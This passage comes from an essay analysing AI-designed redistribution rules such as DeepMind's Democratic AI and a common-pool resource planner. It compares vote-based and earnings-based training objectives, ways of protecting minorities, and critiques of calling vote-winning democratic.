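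These figures assume that everyone is honest. If people can misreport their preferences, the majority can always find a report that makes the average equal to what it really wants. With a minority of 30 per cent and an angle of 90 degrees, the majority only has to exaggerate its position by about 25 degrees, away from the minority, and the minority wins nothing. Feffer and colleagues prove that the majority wins every dispute whenever the game has a Nash equilibrium in which each group settles on one report. For a 30 per cent minority, such an equilibrium exists as long as the angle is below about 155 degrees. Above that, each group always has a reason to change its report in response to the other's. Members who know the direction of the average and the size of each group would choose the same reports without conspiring.

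The result doesn't carry over directly to the investment game, because players there voted on two rules they had tried, and nobody gains by misreporting in a choice between two options. But it shows that replacing votes with a richer description of what people want, and then averaging, isn't enough to protect a minority. Giving all the arrows the same length stops any individual from having too much influence, but it also means that a person who cares a great deal counts as much as one who hardly cares.

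Feffer and colleagues consider two other ways of combining preferences. Taking the median of each number separately removes any individual's incentive to lie, but the majority wins every dispute even when everyone is honest. Randomised dictatorship, which picks one person at random and follows that person's preferences, also removes the incentive to lie, and it is proportional, so a 30 per cent minority gets its way 30 per cent of the time. The objection is that it leaves too much to chance, and people may not want a stranger to decide something important for them.

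A lottery chose the rule for the last four rounds of the investment game. It worked like drawing one ballot at random and following it, which is a form of randomised dictatorship. This is better for the minority than majority rule, but only if one of the two rules on the ballot suits the minority. The network was trained to win as many votes as it could, and it wasn't rewarded for making sure the minority had such a rule to vote for.

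A group that makes many decisions can give each faction its share over time without relying on chance. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) studies methods for doing this and tests them on the Moral Machine data. In a small experiment with 100 rounds, a single model trained on everyone's answers performed much like a rule that always picks the option with the most approvals, which suggests that pooling the data favoured majority opinion. Proportional methods need a series of decisions, so they would help little with a single tax system that stays in force for decades.

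### What protection would cost

The two rules from the start of this section can be used to test other objectives. One raises three players' summed relative payouts by 2 each and cuts the fourth player's by 5, and the other raises everyone's by 0.5.

| Measure | Three gain 2, one loses 5 | All four gain 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected votes | 2.83 | 2.67 |
| Chance of at least three votes | 84% | 60% |
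| Chance of all four votes | 0.1% | 20% |
| Sum of gains and losses | +1 | +2 |
| Worst result for any player | −5 | +0.5 |

**Supermajorities.** The traditional protection for minorities is to require more than a bare majority. In a group of four, a majority already needs three votes, or 75 per cent, so a two-thirds or three-quarters threshold would change no result. Only unanimity protects a minority of one. Meltzer and Richard mention the Swedish economist Knut Wicksell, who concluded that government spending and taxes would need everyone's consent. But unanimity gives each player a veto, which they can use to hold out for a larger share. In (10, 2, 2, 2), a head player who contributes nothing under equal sharing earns 12.4 coins if the tail players contribute all of theirs. If equal sharing is what happens when the group can't agree, the head player can reject any rule that pays less.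 Paying the head player 12.4 coins would take nearly half of the 25.6 coins in a full fund and leave each tail player with at most 4.4, compared with 6.4 under an equal split. Unanimity therefore favours whoever does best without an agreement, which in this case is the richest player.

The hard constraint that Koster and colleagues have in mind could be a floor, a minimum payout that no rule may go below. A natural choice is each player's endowment, so that nobody ends a round with less than they started with. In (10, 4, 4, 4) with full contributions, a rule with this floor pays the head player 10 coins and each tail player 8.4, while the liberal egalitarian rule pays everyone 8.8. If people would contribute everything under either rule, the floor leaves each tail player 0.4 coins a round worse off, and the voting formula gives it only 1.44 of the four votes. But if the head player would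 keep everything without the floor, each tail player gains 2 coins a round from it, and it wins nearly all four votes. The floor therefore loses votes when the minority has no leverage, which is when the minority needs it most.

A soft constraint would subtract a penalty from the expected votes for every point that a player loses. In the test case, a penalty of 0.04 votes per point is enough to reverse the choice. Other cases would need different penalties, since a penalty can be too small to have any effect or so large that the votes become irrelevant. Koster and colleagues see an advantage of Democratic AI in relieving researchers, who may be biased or unrepresentative, of the burden of choosing an objective. Adding a constraint gives up part of this advantage, because somebody has to choose the penalty or the floor.

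Weighting preferences by intensity means adding up gains and losses instead of counting votes, so a large loss can outweigh several small gains. This is easy in the game, where the computer knows every payout. Outside it, the designer would usually have to ask people how strongly they feel, and they would have a reason to exaggerate. The result also depends on the units. If gains are measured in relative payouts, moving one coin from the head player to a tail player in (10, 2, 2, 2) lowers the head player's relative payout by 0.1 and raises the tail player's by 0.5. The sum rises by 0.4 however much the head player has already lost. Under the voting formula, extra coins for the tail players add less to the objective once their votes are almost certain. A head player might therefore do even worse under the summed objective than under vote counting, and their only protection would be the threat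 of holding back coins. If the designer adds up coins instead, the transfer cancels out, and the objective becomes the group's total earnings.

A designer could also use maximin, which judges each rule by the result for the player who does worst. This is close to John Rawls's argument in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that inequalities are just only if they benefit the least advantaged. Maximin picks the second rule in the test case, but it matters whether "worst" means the biggest loser or the poorest player. If it means the biggest loser, maximin protects whoever the new rule hurts, including a rich head player, and tends to preserve existing advantages. If it means the poorest player, maximin protects the tail players, and the head player counts only insofar as they need his or her contributions. If the head player in (10, 4, 4, 4) were strictly self-interested, a designer protecting the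 poorest player would pay him or her just over 10 coins, because each tail player would then earn about 8.4 coins, compared with 6.4 if the head player withdrew.

Unlike the other measures, maximin by earnings would protect a player who has 2 coins when the other three have 10 each, and who has no leverage and only one vote. But it doesn't count what the others earn. A rule that gives the poorest player one more coin scores higher even if it costs each of the other three five coins, and they would vote against it.

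## Training for total earnings instead of votes

Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, much the same team as for Democratic AI, trained a network to raise a group of players' total earnings rather than to win votes. They published the work in Nature Communications in March 2025 as *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour in a common-pool resource problem*. An earlier version, *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour on a common pool resource problem* (2024), has a longer supplement.

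### A pool that can run dry

Four players depend on a shared pool, which their screens show as a field of 200 flowers. In each round a planner offers every player some of the flowers. Players decide how many to return and keep the rest as coins. Each returned flower becomes 1.4 flowers, but the pool never holds more than 200, and an empty pool cannot recover:

new pool = min(200, old pool − sum of offers + 1.4 × sum of returns).

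A sample screen in the preprint by Koster and colleagues shows how quickly the pool can shrink. The planner offers 50 flowers to each player, and the four return 14, 0, 0 and 28. The 42 returned flowers become 58.8, which is all that is available for the next round. The players keep 158 coins between them.

If everyone had returned five sevenths of the offer, the pool would have stayed at 200 and the group would have kept about 57 coins each round. Over 40 rounds, with everyone keeping everything in the last, the group would have earned about 2,430 coins, compared with 200 if everyone had kept everything in the first round.

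In the investment game, players received an endowment every round whatever they had done before. Here the planner's offer is the endowment, so a player who is offered nothing has nothing to return, and a rule can permanently exclude someone. This game also has no head player. All four start with the same prospects, so any inequality comes from how they play and how the planner responds.

### What changed in the method

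The researchers followed the same steps as in 2022 but scored the network on the total coins the four players kept over 40 rounds. This removed the voting formula and the rival rule from training, but it also meant that the researchers chose the goal themselves, which the 2022 study was meant to avoid.

The planner had more freedom than the designer network. It could leave part of the pool undistributed, it received the size of the pool as an input, and it had a memory of earlier rounds. Koster and colleagues also trained a version without memory and report that it did almost as well, but they give no figures. The 2022 study left open how much memory helps, and this comparison is the closest the team has come to measuring it.

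The virtual players learned from 537 games, 303 under random or hand-written rules and 234 under an early version of the planner. From the saved networks, the researchers picked four that earned a lot under the hand-written rules and little under the random one. This favours virtual players that respond sensibly to a rule, which may not be the most accurate imitations of real players. The choice seems to have done no harm, because the simulations later predicted how real groups would fare under a rule that was not in the training data.

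### Welfare without conditions, and strict reciprocity

The planner's competitors came from a simple family of rules. With *R* for the size of the pool and *w* for a number between 0 and 1, each player's offer is

*w* × *R*/4 + (1 − *w*) × *R* × (the player's last return / everyone's last returns).

When *w* is 1, offers are equal, which is a form of unrestricted welfare, and when *w* is 0, offers are proportional, so players receive help only if they have helped. After the sample round above, equal offers would give each player 14.7 flowers. Proportional offers would give them 19.6, 0, 0 and 39.2, and the two players who returned nothing would never receive anything again.

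In Experiment 1, 640 people played in 160 groups, with 40 groups under each of four rules. Players didn't know how long the game would last and earned money only for the rounds up to one drawn at random, so they couldn't predict a last round in which to take everything.

| Rule | Games that lasted 40 rounds | Games that lasted with all four players | Gini coefficient of earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
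| Equal (*w* = 1) | 5% | 5% | about 0.1 |
| Mixed (*w* = ½) | 30% | 30% | about 0.1 |
| Proportional (*w* = 0) | 60% | 0% | just under 0.4 |
| Trained planner | 65% | 36% or 55% | just over 0.2 |

The low inequality in the first two rows mostly reflects groups in which everybody soon had nothing more to gain. Proportional offers kept the pool from running out by leaving only a few players in the economy, often just one. The figure in the last row is uncertain because the article gives it as 55 per cent "of these" lasting games. There were 26 such games, and 55 per cent of 26 is not a whole number, but 55 per cent of all 40 games is exactly 22, so the higher figure is more likely.

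Groups under the planner also earned more than groups under proportional offers. Koster and colleagues report a total about 150 per cent "greater", which could mean one and a half times as much or two and a half times. Their rank test is easier to interpret, and implies that the planner's group earned more in about 71 per cent of possible pairings between the two conditions.

### Generous when the pool is full

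The planner made more equal offers when the pool was large and rewarded generous players more selectively when it was small. To test whether pool size caused this, the researchers gave the network false pool sizes in games with virtual players. When they understated the pool by 90 per cent, the planner's offers became about as unequal as proportional ones, and when they overstated it, the offers became more equal.

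When a player returned nothing, the planner usually offered them nothing for one to five rounds and then made a fairly generous offer. Proportional offers exclude such a player permanently, while equal offers never do. Koster and colleagues compare the planner's approach to forgiving strategies in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, which punish a betrayal but soon return to cooperation.

They also suggest that the planner coaxed players into giving, because offers were more closely related to what players returned in the same round than in the round before. This is weak evidence because players can't return more than they were offered, so large offers and large returns will go together even if generous offers don't make players more willing to give.

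Describing the exclusions as penalties for free riders is also incomplete. In the preprint's supplement, Koster and colleagues note that, compared with a simpler rule they wrote later, the trained planners excluded players who had just returned a sizeable amount, and the planner would have looked arbitrary to those players.

### A rule that people can read

That simpler rule keeps the formula for the hand-written rules but lets *w* depend on the pool:

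*w* = (*R*/200)²².

The researchers tried a range of exponents on virtual players and kept the one that produced the highest total earnings. An exponent of 22 makes offers almost strictly proportional until the pool is nearly full. The table shows the offers when one player returned nothing in the last round and the other three returned equal amounts.

| Pool | Weight on equal offers | Offer to the player who returned nothing | Offer to each of the others |
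|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1.00 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| 190 | 0.32 | 15.4 | 58.2 |
| 180 | 0.10 | 4.4 | 58.5 |
| 150 | 0.002 | 0.1 | 50.0 |

The pool has to be this full because a readmitted player needs a substantial offer to take part again. Whether an excluded player is readmitted therefore depends on how much the others return. If one of four players keeps all 50 flowers and the other three return five sevenths, the pool falls from 200 to 150 and the free rider is excluded. The remaining three can hold the pool at 150 indefinitely while keeping as many coins as before. To bring the fourth player back, they have to return more than five sevenths. Groups often did so in practice, since most exclusions under this rule were short.

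Experiment 2 compared the written rule, the planner and proportional offers, with 40 groups for each. Groups earned more under both the written rule and the planner than under proportional offers. Earnings under the written rule and the planner did not differ significantly, but players were more equal under the written rule. The researchers then retrained the planner on 990 games, including those from the first two experiments, and compared it with the written rule in Experiment 3, with 80 groups for each. This time groups earned more under the planner (*z* = 2.35), and they were again more equal under the written rule (*z* = 5.64). By the same conversion as before, the planner's group earned more in about 61 per cent of pairings, and the written rule's group was more equal in about 76 per cent.

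The planner's advantage grew as players gained experience. In Experiment 4, 80 groups played three games in a row, half under the retrained planner and half under proportional offers with a full explanation of what it takes to sustain the pool. Earnings rose from game to game under the planner and fell under proportional offers. The planner came out ahead in 64 per cent of pairings in the first game and 89 per cent in the third.

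### Whether efficiency and popularity part ways

After Experiments 2 and 3, players rated their planner on eight statements. They rated the written rule higher than the network. They found it fairer and easier to understand, thought it encouraged cooperation more, and were keener to play under it again, although the network's groups had earned more in Experiment 3.

People seem to have preferred a somewhat poorer but more equal arrangement, but they didn't vote on it. Each group had played under only one of the two rules, so nobody compared them, and rating a rule on a five-point scale had no consequences for the players. In the 2022 study, every player had tried both rules before choosing, and the choice affected the rounds that followed.

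The two groups of players also received different information. Players under the written rule read an explanation of how offers would change with the size of the field. Players under the network read only that the manager aimed to let all players make as much money as possible, a message that Koster and colleagues made "intentionally less informative". The ratings could therefore reflect the more equal earnings, the clearer explanation or the network's less predictable exclusions. The difference in information most obviously affects the ratings for the statement about being easy to understand.

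The evidence that efficiency and popularity diverge is at most suggestive. In the 2022 study, HCRM beat the rational mechanism on both earnings and votes. A cleaner test would have the same groups play under both the network and the written rule, with equally informative descriptions of each, and then vote. The team had used nearly all of this procedure three years earlier.

### What the team says about goals and simulated people

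Tacchetti and colleagues submitted their review of this line of work in November 2023 and published it in PNAS in June 2025. They are candid about the programme's weaknesses, although it is their own and several of them work at Google DeepMind.

Tacchetti and colleagues discuss the AI Economist, which trained a network to set taxes in a simulated world where artificial agents gather materials, trade and build houses. The network's score was productivity multiplied by equality. Although the score rewarded equality, the resulting tax rates exceeded 50 per cent at every income level and were highest for people on lower incomes, reaching 80 per cent. Tacchetti and colleagues think few voters would accept such taxes. They also suggest asking the people affected which outcomes matter before choosing a score, but warn that what people say they want may differ from what they choose.

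The researchers' main worry about simulated people is a circular problem. Designing a good rule requires good models of how people respond, but the researchers can't record responses to a good rule until they have one. HCMD-zero was one attempt to escape this by repeating the cycle. Even then, imitation can miss sudden shifts in a whole group. They give the example of the telephone, which few people wanted until enough others had one. A model trained on records from before such a shift would not predict it.

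Participants who know that researchers will train a planner on their behaviour could also act in ways that steer it in their favour, and Tacchetti and colleagues know of no guarantee against this. Taxpayers would have a much stronger reason to try than the crowd workers, who were playing for a few pounds.

They consider the field largely a proof of concept and say that such rules are not ready for real use, especially in wealth redistribution and public health. The 2025 study suggests starting with more modest uses where data already exist and mistakes do little harm, such as auctions, recommendation systems, incentives in online communities and queues in amusement parks. Koster and colleagues see the written rule as a model for how the technique could inform policymakers without replacing them.

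### Planners for networks of people

*Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning* (McKee, Tacchetti and colleagues, 2023) tested a planner on groups of 16 people instead of groups of four sharing one pool. Each person played a cooperation game for money with the people they were linked to. The planner couldn't move any money and could only recommend making or breaking links. Groups finished with an average cooperation rate of 77.7 per cent under the planner (13 groups) and 42.8 per cent when the links stayed fixed (11 groups). Earlier strategies had separated people who refused to cooperate from those who did, but this planner moved people who refused into small, highly cooperative neighbourhoods. Like the flower planner's short exclusions, this gives them a way back.

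Oin, Zou and Wang (2026), in *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games*, put the pool itself on a network. Each of 50 players has a local pool shared with their neighbours, and those with many neighbours take part in many pools. The players are simulations, and no people took part. At each step a player picks a random neighbour and copies that neighbour's choice to cooperate or not with probability

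1 / (1 + exp(own payoff − neighbour's payoff)).

If the neighbour earned 2 units more, the chance of copying is 88 per cent. These players imitate success, but they don't resent unfair treatment or anticipate what the planner will do.

The planner's score was the average wealth of the population. Equal sharing led to a collapse, and proportional sharing left about half the players cooperating, with a Gini coefficient of about 0.65. On networks where a few players have many links, the trained planner brought cooperation close to 100 per cent with a Gini coefficient of about 0.3.

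When Oin and colleagues trained the planner on the score alone, without letting it imitate existing rules, all eight attempts failed, with average cooperation of 5 per cent. Imitating equal and proportional sharing raised average cooperation to 61 per cent. The planner succeeded, in seven of eight attempts, only when they added a pool-dependent rule from the 2025 flower study. People had written that rule after studying an earlier network.

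The researchers then approximated the planner with a mixture of simple rules whose weights depend on local wealth and the number of links. On new networks and over much longer games, the trained planner's performance dropped on two of the four network types, while the mixture kept performing well on all four. This is the second study in which a readable rule matched or outperformed the neural network it came from.

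The two readable rules respond differently to scarcity. The flower rule shares equally when resources are plentiful and becomes strict when they run low. On networks where everyone has the same number of links, the mixture gives equal sharing its greatest weight, about 40 per cent, in the poorest neighbourhoods, and only 1 or 2 per cent in moderately wealthy ones. The approximation is least accurate in the poorest neighbourhoods, but the difference makes sense because players in the network game live off their own savings and can't cooperate once these fall below a minimum. Keeping the poorest above that minimum preserves future contributions. In the flower game, coins that players keep never return to the pool. The better response to scarcity depends on the economy, so neither rule should be taken as a general principle of redistribution.

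### What each goal counts

The flower game shows how the two goals are alike and how they differ. Suppose the planner hands out the whole pool each round and the players return just enough to keep its size steady. The table gives four possible outcomes.

| Situation | Coins each player keeps per round | Group total per round |
|---|---|---|
| Pool at 200, all four take part | 14.3, 14.3, 14.3, 14.3 | 57.1 |
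| Pool at 200, one player shut out | 19.0, 19.0, 19.0, 0 | 57.1 |
| Pool at 200, one player alone | 57.1, 0, 0, 0 | 57.1 |
| Pool at 150, all four take part | 10.7, 10.7, 10.7, 10.7 | 42.9 |

The first three rows have the same total earnings, so training on that total would not favor any of them over the others. If players vote for their own gain, the second row beats the first by three votes to one, so training on votes would favor excluding a player. The same voters would choose the fourth row over the third to avoid being excluded, even though the group would earn a quarter less. Training on votes therefore protects a majority from exclusion but can lower total earnings, while training on total earnings does not protect any particular player.

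Unlike votes, total earnings reflect the size of a loss. A planner trained on total earnings would reject the earlier example of a vote-winning rule that gives three players 8 coins each and takes 50 from the fourth. But it would accept the rule if the three gained 17 coins each, because the total would rise by 1.

The trained flower planner kept inequality fairly low although its score did not require this. One reason may be that a lone player returns more flowers than the pool needs, as Koster and colleagues found in simulations. Any growth above 200 flowers is lost, so including others could raise the total. The score gives the planner a reason to keep players equal only while doing so raises the total. When the researchers added a penalty for inequality to the score, the simulated players became more equal and the total fell.

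In the investment game, raising total earnings means raising contributions. Tacchetti and colleagues report in *The Good Shepherd* that a related planner learned to encourage contributions in this game, and that its rule carried over to new groups of people. But the libertarian rule also encourages contributions, and it won only about 39 per cent of the votes against HCRM. A planner trained on earnings alone could therefore settle on a rule that most players would vote against.

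Neither score measures whether players understand a rule or think it is fair. Real votes can reflect both, unlike the simulated votes used to train HCRM. In the flower game, the researchers learned what players thought of the planner only from a questionnaire at the end.

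## Whether a rule that wins votes is a democratic one

Koster and colleagues called their method Democratic AI because it trains a network to win votes. Sætra, Borgebund and Coeckelbergh objected to the name in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in September 2022. Their paper, *Avoid diluting democracy by algorithms*, describes the work as "essentially experimental economics coupled with machine learning". Experimental economists test theories about how people make decisions by having them play games, and Koster and colleagues did much the same, with a neural network designing one of the rules.

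The critics object to treating majority voting as the whole of democracy, though they don't dispute the experiments and call the research they discuss potentially important and of high quality. They make similar complaints about a project in which citizens specify an algorithm's goals, and about the AI Economist, a tax-setting network, which they cite as an example of the idea that open-source code can democratise policymaking.

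Sætra and colleagues fear that people who see the label "Democratic AI" without knowing the background will think it refers to democracy in general. If democracy comes to mean finding the most popular policy, experts with computers could do it and citizens would have little left to do. Power would then pass to the companies that own the data and the computers, a system they would call oligarchic. They give no evidence that the label has misled anyone, so this part of their argument is a warning about where such language could lead.

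### Four accounts of democracy

The economist Joseph Schumpeter saw democracy as a competition between leaders. Citizens elect a government and let it govern, and the next election gives leaders a reason to govern well. Sætra and colleagues object that an algorithm that finds popular policies leaves out leadership and strategic decisions. Yet Schumpeter's account fits the study better than the other three, because the network competes for votes. The competition was one-sided, since the rival rule never changed during training, and players could not vote the winner out after the last four rounds. The human referees in Experiment 4 were closer to Schumpeter's leaders, because they made decisions each round and earned money for each vote. They lost to the network, which is slight evidence against the idea that sharing a fund needs a leader's judgement, although dividing one fund per round leaves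 little room for strategy.

The political scientist Robert Dahl stressed the importance of organised groups through which parts of the electorate make themselves heard. The players in the investment game were strangers and had no way to organise. Head players in different groups of the (10, 4, 4, 4) condition had much the same interests, and if they had been able to contact one another, they might have jointly refused to contribute until the rule paid them more. The virtual players imitated people who acted alone, so a network trained on them could learn a rule that stops working once people act together.

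In deliberative democracy, a tradition that draws on the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, the better argument should decide, and people may change their preferences as they listen. Players in the experiment saw each other's contributions but could not send messages. A head player who kept all 10 coins could not explain that contributing them would have meant a loss, and the tail players could not reply that they depended on those coins. Real players could at least change their minds after seeing the results, whereas the virtual players voted by a fixed formula.

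Chantal Mouffe, a political theorist, thinks that Habermas's approach is too rationalistic. She holds that politics is about power and conflict, that emotion and identity have a legitimate place in it, and that people cannot and should not reconcile every disagreement. The game contained a conflict, since in the most unequal groups most head players preferred HCRM to the liberal egalitarian rule and most tail players did not. A single vote share does not show that split, and the losing side had no later vote to reopen the question. The conflict was mild, though, because players got their roles by chance for half an hour and had no lasting identity to defend.

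These accounts disagree with one another, so no procedure could satisfy all of them. Schumpeter wanted citizens to elect leaders and then leave them alone, while Habermas wanted citizens to debate issues with one another. Many real ballots would also fall short. A referendum, for example, usually offers two options that somebody else wrote. But it normally follows a public campaign, its drafters have to defend the question, and the losers can organise and try again. The votes in the study had none of these features, and Sætra and colleagues are right that a vote alone is a thin version of democracy.

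### What a different experiment could change

The researchers had good reasons for keeping the players silent and the rules unexplained. If players had talked, one persuasive person could have swung a group's vote, and it would have been harder to tell how much the rules themselves mattered. Silence is a sensible control for testing whether a network can find a rule that people vote for. It is a weakness only if someone treats the votes as evidence that people would consent to live under the rule after thinking it over.

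A new experiment could remove several of these limits:

- Players could discuss the two referees before voting.
- The researchers could give them a plain description of each rule.
- Groups could propose a third rule, or reject both and return to equal sharing.

Any of these changes might alter the result. Players might like HCRM's penalty for low contributions more after hearing that it protects people who contribute, or less after hearing from a tail player who had 2 coins and lost most of a payout by keeping one.

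Letting people discuss the rules would make a better test, but it would not change how the network learns. Because its virtual players do not talk to each other, the network learns what wins votes without discussion. To bring discussion into training, the researchers would need simulated players who argue and change their minds as people do. Language models can produce the arguments, but those tested in public goods games so far do not reliably reproduce even how much people contribute.

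An experiment of this kind could show at most that a majority preferred one rule to another, which is not enough to justify the name "Democratic AI". The study's title also contains a more accurate description, "human-centred mechanism design", and none of the results depends on the word "democratic".

### The researchers' answer

Koster and colleagues anticipated part of the criticism. They say in the 2022 article that their results do not support "AI government", in which machines make policy without human intervention, and they cite an earlier article by Sætra among other works on that idea. They present Democratic AI as a research method for designing potentially beneficial mechanisms. They also distinguish developing a policy from implementing it, which they leave to elected representatives. Sætra and colleagues do not discuss this disclaimer.

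The disclaimer addresses the fear that a network will govern, but it applies less to the earlier stages, when somebody chooses the problem, the options and the measure of success. Elected representatives who come in at the end would receive a finished rule and its vote share. They could reject the rule, but legislators normally do much of their work by amending proposals, and that would be difficult here because changing one part of a learned rule might make it less popular with voters.

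Three years later, Tacchetti and colleagues, five of whom had worked on the 2022 study, went further and conceded that training AI on votes gives "only a limited version of democracy". They cite the critique and say that this version lacks deliberation, institutions and representative leadership. They suggest choosing participants more carefully, for example by an unbiased lottery, and developing better voting rules. They also hope that language technology will help people reach agreement by talking as well as by voting.

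### What the voters decided and what the researchers decided

The researchers claim that using votes spared them from choosing an objective, and in one important respect it did. Nobody at DeepMind had to decide how much of its total earnings a group should give up for more equality, because training the network to win votes settled that balance. But the researchers made many other choices that shaped the result.

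| Choice | What the researchers chose | What it affected |
|---|---|---|
| Voters | Crowd workers in the UK and USA, with one vote each | Whose preferences counted |
| Endowments | One player with 10 coins and three with an equal or smaller sum, assigned by chance | Who formed the majority, and whether anyone had earned an advantage |
| Starting point | Equal sharing, shown as the "original" earnings | What players compared each rule with |
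| Reach of the rule | The public fund only | Whether a rule could take coins that players had kept |
| Form of the network | No memory, and the same payout for players with the same endowment and contribution | Whether a rule could show favouritism or reward past generosity |
| Rival in training | The liberal egalitarian rule | What the network had to beat |
| Voting formula | Relative payouts, with a slope of 1.4 | How much a coin counted for richer and poorer players |

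Some of these choices are moral positions. Leaving the private accounts alone protects a kind of property right, and paying identical players the same amount follows a principle of fairness. Both seem reasonable for a small game, but the players did not vote on them.

The voting formula is a harder case because the researchers based it on votes in their pilot sessions. But its extra weight for coins paid to poorer players affected what the network learned, and later votes only partly supported that weighting.

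Real players did check the result, since HCRM had to win their votes as well as those of simulated players. But they could only choose between two rules. A player who thought both rules took too much from the head player, or that the computer should have rewarded past generosity, could not say so on the ballot.

HCMD-zero later did without the outside rival and the hand-written voting formula, but the researchers still chose the game, the endowments, the starting point and the form of the network. Tacchetti and colleagues acknowledge that whoever trains AI on people's preferences must still decide which groups to sample and how to combine what they want.

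### From counting votes to producing agreement

Sætra took the complaint further in *Computation and Deliberation*, a December 2024 article in Communications of the ACM about the Habermas Machine, an AI mediator that Tessler and colleagues presented in Science that year. The system collects the views of a group and writes statements that its members can endorse, and people supported its statements more than those of human mediators. At least two of the system's developers, Raphael Koster and Lucy Campbell-Gillingham, had also worked on Democratic AI.

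Unlike players of the investment game, people who use the machine put their views into words, and the result can differ from what any of them first wanted. Sætra argues that this does not make up for what the game lacked, because participants deal with the machine and not with each other. In his view, trust, respect and empathy grow out of friction between people, which the machine removes. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement and endorsement but not whether participants came to understand or respect their opponents. Sætra also worries that people may accept the machine's statements too readily because they see it as neutral.

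The two systems have a similar weakness as models of democracy. One looks for a rule that people will vote for and the other for a statement they will endorse, and either can succeed while the people involved learn nothing about one another. Researchers could test whether they do learn by asking participants about their opponents before and after a session with the machine, and doing the same for groups that talked face to face. If people learned as much about each other with the machine, the objection would be much weaker. Until someone runs that comparison, Sætra's claim that contact between people is essential rests mainly on democratic theory.

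In a later interview, Pondering AI's *The Problem of Democracy with Henrik Skaug Sætra*, Sætra calls Democratic AI "democratic in name" but useful for many things. He argues that people work out what they want through politics and keep revising it, so no fixed target can replace that process. He also considers it a political choice to turn politics into something a computer can calculate. His argument bears on votes as a training goal because HCRM's weights were frozen after training, so the rule could not follow any later change in what people wanted. HCMD-zero's training went back to new players seven times, but it used their contributions and votes, without access to their reasons.

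### Where the public could have a say

*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) uses "democratic AI" in a different sense, to mean AI whose development and governance are influenced or controlled by democratic processes. It calls a process democratic if the participants are in some sense equal at an essential stage. The vote in the investment game meets that minimum, because each player had one ballot of equal weight.

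They also grade how much power an organisation hands over, on a scale from 0 to 5:

- **0:** The organisation decides alone.
- **1:** A democratic process informs the decision.
- **2:** The process produces a complete decision, which the organisation can still amend or veto.
- **3:** The decision is binding.
- **4:** Binding processes start automatically when certain conditions arise.
- **5:** The public also controls when and how such processes take place.

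The study's level depends on the decision. The vote on the last four rounds was binding, which puts it at level 3, but it settled a very small decision that the researchers had framed. Level 1 better describes the design of HCRM, because the players' behaviour and votes informed researchers who decided when to ask and what to ask about. Collective Constitutional AI, a project by the AI company Anthropic, reached about the same level. In it, a roughly representative group of Americans proposed and rated principles for a language model, whereas the players could not make proposals of their own.

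Ovadya and colleagues warn that a higher level is not always better, because an organisation may bind itself to a badly made decision. They therefore also ask how representative, informed and deliberative a process is. The study's vote does poorly on all three, because nobody knows how well the crowd workers represented the public, and the players received no explanation and could not talk to each other. Giving such a vote binding power over a tax system would be worse than using it as advice.

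Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, argue that affected people should have a say at every stage of development, including whether to build a system, which data to use, what to train it for and whether to deploy it. In Democratic AI, players supplied the data and judged the finished rule. The network was trained to win their votes, but they had no say in whether that should be the goal or whether a network should design a redistribution rule at all.

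Even if people were asked earlier, a majority could still decide the outcome. Bachmann and colleagues suggest, for instance, that people could set minimum standards before development starts, and that taking the median of their proposals would limit the influence of extreme ones. But in the investment game, three tail players who agreed on a low minimum payout for the head player would determine the median.

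They also propose judging a system by several formal properties, including respect for a majority's wishes. Another property is Pareto efficiency, which means that a system should not choose an outcome if a different one would be better for somebody and worse for nobody. The voting formula used to train HCRM can fail this test if players care about their earnings, because it counts only payouts. The table shows two possible outcomes of a round in (10, 4, 4, 4).

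| | Outcome A | Outcome B |
|---|---|---|
| Head player contributes | 0 | 10 |
| Each tail player contributes | 4 | 1 |
| Payout to head player | 0 | 10.3 |
| Payout to each tail player | 6.4 | 3.5 |
| Earnings of head player | 10.0 | 10.3 |
| Earnings of each tail player | 6.4 | 6.5 |

Everyone's total earnings are higher in B. But if each outcome lasted ten rounds, the three simulated tail players would almost certainly vote for A, because their payouts are higher there, and A would win by three votes to one. The example is contrived, and real players looking at their total earnings might well choose B.

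Bachmann and colleagues propose testing AI systems by counting how often they violate such properties. Running the same check on the voting formula in simulated games before training would have shown how often it favors a rule that leaves everybody poorer.
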